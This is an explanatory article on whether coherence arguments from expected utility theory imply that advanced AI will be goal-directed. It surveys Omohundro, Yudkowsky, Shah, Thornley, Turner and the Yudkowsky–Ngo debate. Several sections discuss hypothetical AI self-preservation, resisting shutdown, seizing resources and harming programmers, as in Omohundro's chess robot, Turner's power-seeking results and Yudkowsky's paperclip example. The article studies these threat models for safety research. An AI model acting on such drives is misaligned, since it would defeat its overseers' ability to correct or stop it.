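# Do coherence arguments show that advanced AI will be a goal-directed agent?

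## The argument from coherence to goal-directed AI

In decision theory, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency will end up worse off by its own standards. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The rules come from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s. Economists and philosophers have mostly used coherence arguments to defend views about how people ought to choose. From about 2007, some researchers concerned with the long-term risks of AI used them to predict how advanced AI would behave. They reasoned that if inconsistent preferences make an agent lose things it values, a sufficiently capable AI would get rid of the inconsistencies. It would then behave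 like an agent that maximizes a utility function, steering towards some goal in whatever circumstances it meets. This prediction influenced what kind of research they thought would make advanced AI safe. Researchers still dispute whether it follows from the mathematics.

### The axioms and the theorem

Expected utility theory deals with preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is simply a lottery with one entry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions on an agent's preferences, the VNM axioms:

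- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble that almost certainly yields X, and otherwise Z, still beats Y, provided the chance of Z is small enough. Likewise, a gamble that almost certainly yields Z, and otherwise X, is still worse than Y.
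- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and the same holds for any other odds. What the two gambles have in common makes no difference.

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the theorem in its classical form. If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function *u* that assigns a number, a utility, to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery *L* that yields outcome *o*<sub>i</sub> with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, that is

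$$EU(L)=\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)$$

The agent likes *L* at least as much as another lottery *M* exactly when *EU(L)* is at least as large as *EU(M)*. Conversely, an agent whose preferences violate even one of the axioms has no such function.

Suppose someone is choosing between the beach and a museum. The beach has utility 10 if it is sunny and 2 if it rains, while the museum has utility 6 in any weather. If the chance of sun is 60%, the beach has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so it is the better choice. If the chance of sun falls to 40%, the beach's expected utility falls to 5.2, and the museum is the better choice.

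The utilities are derived from the person's preferences. We can assign the best and worst outcomes any two values, here 10 and 2, and then find the chance of sun that would make the person indifferent between beach and museum. Continuity ensures that there is such a chance. If it is 50%, the museum's utility must be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The scale is arbitrary, as with temperature, so multiplying every utility by three and adding five changes none of the choices. The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent makes its choices, which fit the formula whether or not the agent has ever calculated anything.

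### Money pumps

One common argument that an agent's preferences should obey the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it began but poorer. For example, an agent might prefer bananas to apples, cherries to bananas, and apples to cherries, and be willing to pay a penny for each swap. If it starts with an apple, a trader can offer it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a cherry for the banana and a penny, and finally the original apple for the cherry and a penny. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with the apple it started with, three cents poorer. Its preferences give it no reason to stop there, so the trader can repeat the cycle.

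No utility function fits this agent. It would have to give the banana a higher number than the apple, the cherry a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the cherry, so the apple's number would have to be higher than itself. The example does not depend on the agent caring about money for its own sake. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses a similar cycle to point out that if money buys fruit, an agent that loses money has lost fruit it wanted.

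The fruit cycle violates transitivity. A subtler money pump works against agents that violate independence. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) builds one from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in human choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin flip in front of it, where heads means no prize. If getting nothing has utility zero, the first preference requires *u*($1m) to be greater than 0.9 × *u*($5m), and the second requires it to be smaller.

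To show how such a person can be made to lose money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings. Setting A gives a certain $1 million, and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and in one minute a coin flip will decide whether the person gets nothing or gets what the switch is set to. Before the flip, the person is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin then comes up in the person's favour. Now the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back to A, and has spent two cents to end up with the original setting. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy, here leaving the switch alone, does strictly better.

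The VNM theorem takes the four axioms as premises and derives a utility function from them, without involving losses or traders. A money pump, by contrast, is a practical argument for accepting one of the axioms, and it needs assumptions of its own. The fruit trader, for instance, profits only if the agent judges each offer by its current preferences and ignores the trades it has already made. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the distinction between the theorem and money pumps central to *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), and adds that the arguments have a different conclusion in AI safety than in philosophy. Gustafsson (2022), whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* takes the axioms one by one, argues that rationality requires them, whereas the claim about AI is that sufficiently advanced systems will in fact satisfy them.

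Some theorems do deal with dominated strategies directly. Yudkowsky says the real argument behind his demonstrations is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. It shows, roughly, that any rule for choosing actions based on observations either amounts to starting from some set of probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule, or does strictly worse than one that does this. People later disputed how much such results prove without assuming completeness.

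### The argument in five steps

The case that leads from consistency to AI safety research runs as follows.

1. An agent that does not choose as an expected utility maximizer would is liable to pursue dominated strategies. It will give up things it values for nothing.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will choose as an expected utility maximizer would.
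4. Expected utility maximizers are goal-directed: they act so as to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. A powerful one is dangerous if its goal is even slightly wrong.
5. So a theory of ideal agents describes advanced AI, and making such AI safe requires a theory of that kind.

Thornley reconstructs the first three steps in nearly these words, and notes that authors typically go on to the fourth. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Each of the other steps adds a new claim. Step 2 is a forecast about what engineers, competition or the AI itself will do. Step 4 draws a conclusion about an agent's conduct from the form of its preferences, and Rohin Shah's 2018 objection applies to this inference. The claim of danger in step 4 usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, serve very different goals.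 Step 5 is a judgement about research.

Few authors set out all five steps in one place. Two works supplied most of the material.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest form of the prediction. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His talk on the paper at an AI conference in Memphis in March 2008 lays out the reasoning step by step.

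Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system consists of neural networks or theorem provers. He argues that almost any goal gives a powerful system a reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could alter the goal, which would be an equally lasting disaster by the standard of the present goal. The system therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are and to write them down in a form that its later versions will preserve. If its goals compete, as when a machine has to divide its time between chess and checkers (Omohundro's example), it needs some way to weigh them, and a utility function provides one.

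He then uses the expected utility theorem in the form given in step 1, that an agent either behaves as if it maximizes expected utility or can lose resources with no compensating benefit. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller wastes time and energy driving in circles, even without a trader to exploit these preferences.

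His argument for step 2 contrasts AIs with people and animals. Markets and natural selection select against only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, which is why humans remain only partly rational. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to examine its own structure for every possible vulnerability and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. The limit of that process is the rational agent of economics. In another talk, in November 2007, he said that the economic theory describes real people rather badly but would describe AIs extremely well. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his forecast, identifies as a key assumption that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. Levine argues for step 2 without relying on self-modification, suggesting that competition may over time select for agents that a utility function describes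 well, even if nobody designed them that way.

Omohundro argues for step 4 using the example of a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. He argues that this goal leads to self-defence and greed even though nobody built them in. The robot can't win games while switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from switching it off. More computing power and energy would let it play better and for longer, so it will try to get them, and nothing in its utility function counts against stealing them. It will also protect its utility function, since a version of the robot that cared about something else would win fewer games.

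He also reaches a conclusion close to step 5. A system that can rewrite every part of itself may discard any safeguard its designers add, but it always has a reason to keep its utility function. In the November talk he concluded that the utility function is "really the only lever" people have over the long-term behaviour of such systems, and that designers should choose it deliberately before the systems settle on one themselves.

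Omohundro's first definition includes a goal. He uses the theorem to argue that a system that already pursues something will come to pursue it consistently.

### Yudkowsky's essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote his essay in 2017 for Arbital, a site for explaining mathematics. The essay mainly defends step 1. He asks why anyone should expect an AI to reason in utilities and probabilities, since it would have no reason to do so just because textbooks use them. He answers that many separate demonstrations point to the same structure, including the fruit-swapping and switch-flipping cases. Others show that an agent will accept a bad bet or refuse a free gain if its probabilities for the possible results of a coin toss do not add up to one.

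Yudkowsky is explicit that none of this determines what an agent should want. In one example, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and an orange, when she could have kept all eight apples by doing nothing. To call that a mistake, Yudkowsky has to assume that Alice would rather have more apples than fewer, but he needs no other assumption about what she wants. In another example, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants to save as many lives as possible. Unless the administrator's spending is consistent with a single price per life (leaving aside options too large for the budget), reallocating the same money would save more people. The administrator may never have thought about that price, and the argument doesn't apply to an administrator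 who wants something else. Yudkowsky takes wants as given, as Omohundro does goals, and works out what follows for an agent that does not waste its chances of satisfying them.

He is more guarded than Omohundro on steps 2 and 3. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine may act inconsistently somewhere. But if humans cannot see the inconsistency, the machine will look coherent to them, and they may as well think about it as if it had consistent preferences. His conclusion is about the best default description of an advanced AI from the outside. The essay does not argue for the danger in step 4, though its reading list includes other pieces on the strategies that capable agents tend to share.

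### Agent foundations

The field that step 5 calls for is agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents as a basis for AI safety. It studies what it is for a system to have goals and beliefs, how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and how far that ideal carries over to agents with limited time and memory. Expected utility theory is its starting point and also a source of its problems, because the textbook agent has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it reasons about. A real AI would be a program running on a computer, perhaps facing other programs that can read its code. Levine's survey describes several results in this area. In one, a program cooperates with another only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program do cooperate, by a theorem of mathematical logic due to Martin Löb, even though each seems bound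 to wait for the other forever. Another result, logical induction, adapts the money-pump test to an agent that cannot compute everything. The agent has to assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove or disprove, so it sets a price on each statement as if it were a share. Its prices count as reasonable if no efficient trader who risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits against them.

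## Why the theorems alone do not imply goals

Step 4 of the argument is that expected utility maximizers are goal-directed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed this step in a 2018 post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. If he is right, we can't infer anything about how an AI will behave from the fact that it maximizes expected utility, so we can't infer that it has goals.

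### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the rule that gives its action after any history of observations and actions. Shah builds a utility function out of the policy itself. For a history *h* and an action *a*,

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under *U*, the agent's own policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn, and a policy that acts differently at some step earns 0 there. So the agent maximizes *U*, whatever its policy is.

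One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If its only other action is to wait, *U* is 1 for each twitch and 0 for each wait, because its policy is to twitch after every history. Over three steps, the robot scores 3, and any policy that waits at least once scores at most 2. The robot therefore maximizes utility perfectly, although nothing inside it calculates a utility.

Shah's robot twitches without trying to twitch as much as possible. He agrees that a superintelligent machine with that aim would be dangerous, since it might gather resources to keep itself twitching, but his robot does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. If the robot breaks down, we can still describe it as maximizing utility by choosing a different utility function, one that assigns the highest value to breaking down at exactly that moment.

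A researcher who had used the same construction in an earlier paper pointed out a flaw in adding up the scores. Suppose that waiting at the first step recharges the robot's battery, so that it runs for five steps instead of three. Waiting once and then twitching four times scores 4, while the robot's own policy scores 3 and so no longer maximizes *U*. Awarding 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had been assuming an agent that runs forever.

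The construction works only because *U* assigns utilities to universe-histories, which are whole sequences of events, including the agent's own actions. It would often fail for a utility function over world-states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment. For example, no assignment of utilities to the three fruits fits the choices of the agent that pays to swap them in a circle. But a utility function over histories can assign 1 to the history in which the agent makes those swaps and pays the pennies, and 0 to every other history. Under that function, the agent loses nothing it values by paying.

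When outcomes are histories and the agent can predict a deterministic world, every lottery is a sure thing. The VNM axioms of continuity and independence concern mixtures of lotteries, so they no longer restrict anything, and Shah concludes that the axioms require little more than transitivity. We only ever observe one history, and we can always rank that history first.

Shah later described the theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a full description of the agent would list its choice in each. If its choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. Under uncertainty there are infinitely many lotteries, and the theorem shows that ten numbers, one per outcome, still suffice. But the theorem does not restrict what those numbers are. Shah added that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a deterministic world,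 where anyone relying on the theorem would have to show that transitive choices lead to catastrophe.

Shah has a similar answer to the claim that a maximizer is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong. A function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest might mistakenly give 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but no disaster follows. The usual warnings concern errors about a broad concept, such as what people care about in their experiences. Those errors arise in the special class of utility functions that do produce goal-directed behaviour.

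### What Shah does not claim

Shah argues that even a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent. It might contain an accurate model of the world and of how to change it, while none of this knowledge affects its movements. He fully agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that conclusion depends on facts about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from a theorem. He also expects an AI with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

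About a year later, Shah still thought his main argument was sound, and he said that people were likely to build goal-directed agents for other reasons. When he wrote the post, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding success, would lead to human-level AI. He had since come to think this more likely, so he expected powerful systems to be more goal-directed than he had before, though he was not certain they would be.

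Shah also conceded that the theorems can yield testable predictions once someone adds detail about a particular system. A critic gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. It has limited energy and presumably doesn't care how it uses that energy, so one can use a coherence argument to predict how it swims. Shah agreed, and said he might change his title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk. He was objecting to an argument that assumes only that the AI is intelligent.

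### Replies that add a premise

A reviewer on the Alignment Forum accepted Shah's mathematics but thought he had misread Yudkowsky. On this reading, Yudkowsky claimed only that an agent which already has goals must maximize expected utility. The texts support the reviewer, since both Yudkowsky and Omohundro take an agent's wants as given. Shah answered that readers came away with the stronger claim whatever Yudkowsky had intended. On the weaker reading, someone still has to explain why the AI would have goals in the first place. (Yudkowsky's own reply, in 2026, was that training would eliminate bizarre preferences over histories.)

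In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez grants that any system maximizes something and asks when it is useful to think of it that way. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected utility maximizer. The easiest way to predict a chess program, for example, is usually to ask which move would help it win. But a short program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then searched for the action with the highest value of *U* would be much longer and no more accurate. The choice of programming language affects the lengths, but only by a fixed amount.

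Shah thought this captured something real about how people use the word "goal", and had suggested a similar idea himself. Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. Shah objected to this version because many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet the laptops are no threat. Another commenter noted that to apply the definition to a proposed AI, one would first have to work out how it would behave, and could then check directly whether it deceives people. Fernandez also needs the claim that systems more intelligent than us will mostly be easiest to predict as maximizers, which he states but leaves to argue for another time.

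A third reply is that utility should range over world-states, as it does in the fruit example. Results from the AI researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues seem to strongly support this reply. They study an agent that moves through a finite set of states, receives a reward in each, and gives later rewards less weight. They pick the reward function at random. If distant rewards still get enough weight, the best policy for most reward functions is to move to where more final states remain within reach.

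Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to one final state, and the right door leads to a hall where the agent can choose between two others. If we draw the three rewards independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so there is a two-thirds chance that a patient agent should go right. If the left door represents shutdown, most reward functions give the agent a reason to avoid it. Turner agrees that for some reward functions the best policy is to twitch or do nothing, but these are a minority.

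The power-seeking result depends on attaching rewards to states. Suppose we instead attach random utilities to complete sequences of actions, with two actions available at each of three steps. Four of the eight possible sequences begin with "left" and four with "right", so neither first move has an advantage. Whether a typical utility function leads to power-seeking therefore depends on whether utilities are attached to states or to action sequences. Turner also acknowledges that one could question whether the rewards people give an AI resemble a random draw.

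Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that theorems of this type assume a particular form of goal and a particular type of environment. He proves more general results for an agent with a random utility function over final outcomes, and concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals. He also shows that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power, which limits what anyone can predict from it. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but he calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of using coherence arguments to justify it.

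Shah responds to the world-state reply by asking why an AI would have preferences over world-states. He can think of reasons, for instance that people will want goal-directed agents, or that training on many tasks will produce a general ability to achieve things. If someone gives such a reason, he is willing to conclude that the AI will be goal-directed. He meant the twitching robot example to show only that some such reason is necessary.

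### Coherence over time

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that the appeal to world-states is harder to defend than it looks. The VNM axioms apply to an agent's preferences among mutually exclusive outcomes at a single time, but the argument about AI concerns what an agent does over a long period. Ngo asks what coherence could mean over such a period, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

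If outcomes are histories, the traveller may simply like going in circles, and no behaviour could count as incoherent. The trip looks like a waste of $150 if outcomes are world-states and the traveller could have stayed put. But defining outcomes as world-states excludes goals that seem reasonable. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world might not show whether this has happened, because the records could be lost or false. Another person might want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

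The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because they come back older and with new memories. Strictly speaking, San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it are different world-states, so even this traveller has not revealed a circular preference. We ignore such differences because they rarely matter to us, but no theorem requires an AI to ignore them. Ngo concludes that it is better to talk about goal-directedness and admit that it is partly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the broad argument.

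Ngo's point about returning to the same state rules out a purely formal test, but it is less of a problem in practice. An engineer who watches a delivery robot drive in circles until its battery runs down will reasonably call this a fault, because the engineer knows what the robot is for. That knowledge is the kind of extra information Shah was asking for.

### Thornley's attack on the first step

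In his 2018 post, Shah accepted that an agent which fails to maximize expected utility risks losing something for nothing. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley denied that any theorem shows this and went through the ones AI safety writers had cited. The VNM, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems derive a utility function from axioms without involving losses. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, as Yudkowsky said, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

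Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent with two options has to do something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

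Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with a one-dollar fee. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because B's utility would have to equal both A's and A-minus's, which differ. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A-minus. Its preferences permit both trades, but if it makes both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

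Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps the album (B). It is no worse off by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

He also proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its trades and its own later choices. Suppose the policy forbids option Y, and the agent likes the only alternative, Z, even less. The policy forbids Y only because the agent gave up an option, X, that it prefers to Y. By transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. An agent with foresight would not have given up X to face a choice between Y and Z.

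If Thornley is right, the arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence are weakened too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms all assume completeness. Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences force it to lose, but it assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Using it to predict how AI will behave therefore requires assuming that an advanced system ignores the options it has already turned down. Thornley sees no reason to assume this, since remembering those options protects the system from loss.

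Shah agreed that completeness was open to doubt, but thought the title overstated the case. He said it is a theorem that if an agent has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it must be representable as an expected utility maximizer, even if people often leave out the completeness condition when they summarize it. Thornley accepted that version. Their disagreement was mostly about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake or had only been brief.

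Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that escapes the complete class theorem, and said he cared whether an agent is dominated, not whether a utility function can represent it. In the same exchange, someone compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete, whereas his agent could be arbitrarily powerful.

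Another challenge involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It ends up with A, but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. Thornley answered that an agent that knew the trades in advance would foresee this and choose A. But he added that he had become less convinced that advanced AI would know its trades in advance.

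### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

In an entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest, Thornley proposed using preferential gaps to design agents that accept shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will usually rank histories in which people press its shutdown button either above or below those in which they don't, which gives it a reason to cause or prevent the press. If the agent were exactly indifferent, any small gain from staying on would make it prefer to stay on. An agent with a preferential gap between the two groups of histories would prefer neither even with such a gain, so it would have no reason to interfere with the button.

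This proposal prompted the most detailed reply to Thornley. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only if they both prefer the new one. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
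| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. If they hold a mushroom pizza, John vetoes anchovy. If they hold anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. Both would do better under a contract in which John sometimes lets mushroom become anchovy and David sometimes lets anchovy become pepperoni. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and the only net effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to commit to complete preferences, and that this is a problem for Thornley's design.

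Thornley replied that the pair does badly because it considers one swap at a time. He suggested that an agent should reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on one. An agent that follows this rule would accept anchovy to reach pepperoni and would not need a contract. Wentworth objected that the rule requires the agent to know which trades are coming, and real agents seldom do. Thornley answered that an uncertain agent can treat the first swap as a lottery over what may follow. Missing an opportunity it never knew about gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

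Another worry is that an agent which keeps respecting its past choices will gradually start to behave as if its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) addresses this with theorems about an agent that chooses between whole plans and rejects any plan that, at an earlier point, was worse than another acceptable plan. Such an agent avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty. The paper compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this does not mean that it preferred the hay, since it could equally have picked the water. If the agent meets choices it had never considered, the theorems permanently limit how close its preferences can come to being complete. One critic on the forum LessWrong replied that this only moves the problem to when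 the agent picks its plan.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument still applies when someone other than the agent anticipates the trades. A designer who knows roughly which trades an AI will face might do better by giving it complete preferences from the start, and training could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Thornley agrees that this could happen, but thinks designers who want an AI to accept shutdown should deliberately preserve the gaps in its preferences. In 2023 he was still trying to work out whether the usual training methods would let them do so.

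## Yudkowsky's case that effective AI will be consequentialist

Shah's objection leaves open why an AI would care about outcomes at all. Yudkowsky answers that anything that does difficult things does them by choosing actions for their effects on the future. He calls such a system "consequentialist", which here has nothing to do with ethics. He explained this view in September 2021, in a series of online conversations where he and Ngo debated how hard it is to make AI safe. The series ended with Shah and Yudkowsky revisiting that debate.

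Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any one of his points the main one, because what he says depends on where the other person is stuck. He also doubted that argument alone could teach the idea, and thought people would have to work through many cases, as they do when learning mathematics.

### Solving problems by search

Yudkowsky describes solving a hard problem as a search. Each possible action *a* has a result *R(a)*, a scoring function *S* rates that result, and the solver looks for an action for which *S(R(a))* is high. Someone packing a car, for example, pictures different arrangements of the bags, checks whether the boot would close, and keeps one that fits. Yudkowsky chose this abstract wording hoping that people would recognise the same structure where nobody mentions goals or utilities.

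Yudkowsky expects machine learning to produce such searches because hard problems contain many subproblems. He thinks training will usually find one pattern that works on all of them before it finds a separate trick for each, and that pattern will also work on problems that were not in the training. His analogy is a system that learns to drive red cars very well. Its designers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't keep it from being able to drive them.

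Ngo suggested that an AI could just as plausibly have something like obedience as its goal. Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer if following rules works as well as pursuing outcomes. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rulebook that did equally well would need a vast number of instructions such as "if you observe this, do that". Ngo accepted this and said he had put his claim far too generally. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the conversation, added that people still have a good reason to prefer rule-followers, because rule-followers are easier to trust and people will accept some loss of competence for that.

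### The cat and the time machine

Yudkowsky does not expect real systems to match the ideal of expected utility exactly. He compares the ideal to a Carnot engine, a theoretical engine that turns heat into work as efficiently as physics allows. Nobody has built one, but every real engine still obeys the laws of thermodynamics. He thinks humans contain only fragments of consequentialism, and that they get results because of those fragments. A person can get food in very different environments, so something inside the person must be finding movements that lead to food.

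Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, which processes sight, seems to recognise patterns without searching for anything. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it was no coincidence that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. A whole cat steers towards an outcome, since it catches mice in varied conditions. But the cat may never imagine several plans and compare them. When it misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and it responds differently next time. These learned responses all help it catch mice because past failures shaped them. Someone who examined the cat's brain piece by piece might not find any part that searches through plans.

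The example is a good reason not to conclude that a neural network has no goals just because we find no search inside it. It also shows that a consequentialist isn't necessarily dangerous, since a cat steers towards mice but nobody worries that it will gather resources or disable its owner. The danger depends on how strong the search is and how widely it ranges. On this point, Yudkowsky relies on his earlier claim that the patterns behind hard problems are general.

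A reader of the transcript tried to distinguish things that reliably bring about some outcome from things that predict and evaluate outcomes internally. Yudkowsky replied that the reader should set the second idea aside for now: "Understand the work before understanding the engines." Here the work is steering the world towards an outcome, and the engine is whatever does the steering.

Yudkowsky imagines a broken time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no beliefs or desires, but it may well emit an output that builds nanomachines and kills the programmers if that would lead to more paperclips. The output's effect on the number of paperclips is a fact about the world, and Yudkowsky thinks any strong enough search for ways to make paperclips will discover it. He admits that a superintelligence would be weaker than the time machine, which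 could pick winning lottery numbers, but he thinks it would still find any route to paperclips that a human can see.

People often reply that some human did impressive work without showing any such tendency. Yudkowsky answers that one then has to look at how that particular human's mind works, and should not expect other minds to share its quirks. Commenters discussed von Neumann, co-author of the utility theorem, as a test case. One described him as a reflective man who knew about utility functions and had opinions well beyond mathematics. Another answered that he was terrified of dying at the end of his life, but had overeaten for years and reportedly wrecked a car about once a year. Another comment argued that nobody claims humans are perfect consequentialists, only that they succeed to the extent that they resemble one. On this view von Neumann's driving is not a counterexample, but the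 claim becomes harder to test, because we can count any success as resemblance and any failure as a lack of it.

### A system that only writes plans

Ngo proposed an AI that writes plans for people to read but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that if the AI selects plans that would lead to a certain outcome, it is already searching over actions by their results. He compared a planner that isn't consequentialist to water that isn't wet. He also thought that having a person carry out the plans would add little safety. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a human retypes them into an email.

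Ngo then described a more limited planner, which takes any goal and any situation, real or hypothetical, and returns a plan that would work there. Its plans are aimed at outcomes, but the planner itself isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce it, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them care explicitly about that. A plan that would harm its operators in the imagined situation might also harm the real people who read it. And anyone could give the planner a description of the actual world, which would make it as dangerous as an ordinary agent with no internal change.

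That is a larger concession than the remark about water suggests, because it allows that a system can plan without acting on the world in pursuit of a goal, which is the kind of conduct step 4 is about. In the discussion under Shah's post, someone gave the example of Google Maps, which plans routes but doesn't try to gain resources. A reviewer answered that Google Maps works inside a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model and discover how useful resources are. The reviewer also thought that a person who blindly follows a plan they can't understand has in effect become an extension of the AI. On that view, a planner's safety depends on whether people can understand its plans well enough to reject some of them.

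### Ngo's alternative

Ngo thought AI could come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic, meaning that it would have fewer large-scale motivations and be less able to pursue them over long periods. He argued that humans became agentic under particular conditions. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, and their societies rewarded people who sought power. Genes also pass on little knowledge, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew. Evolution hardly selected human brains for doing science. He concluded that it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

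Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at analysing the results, but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that such limits may not hold. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky said a hundredfold one wouldn't surprise him.

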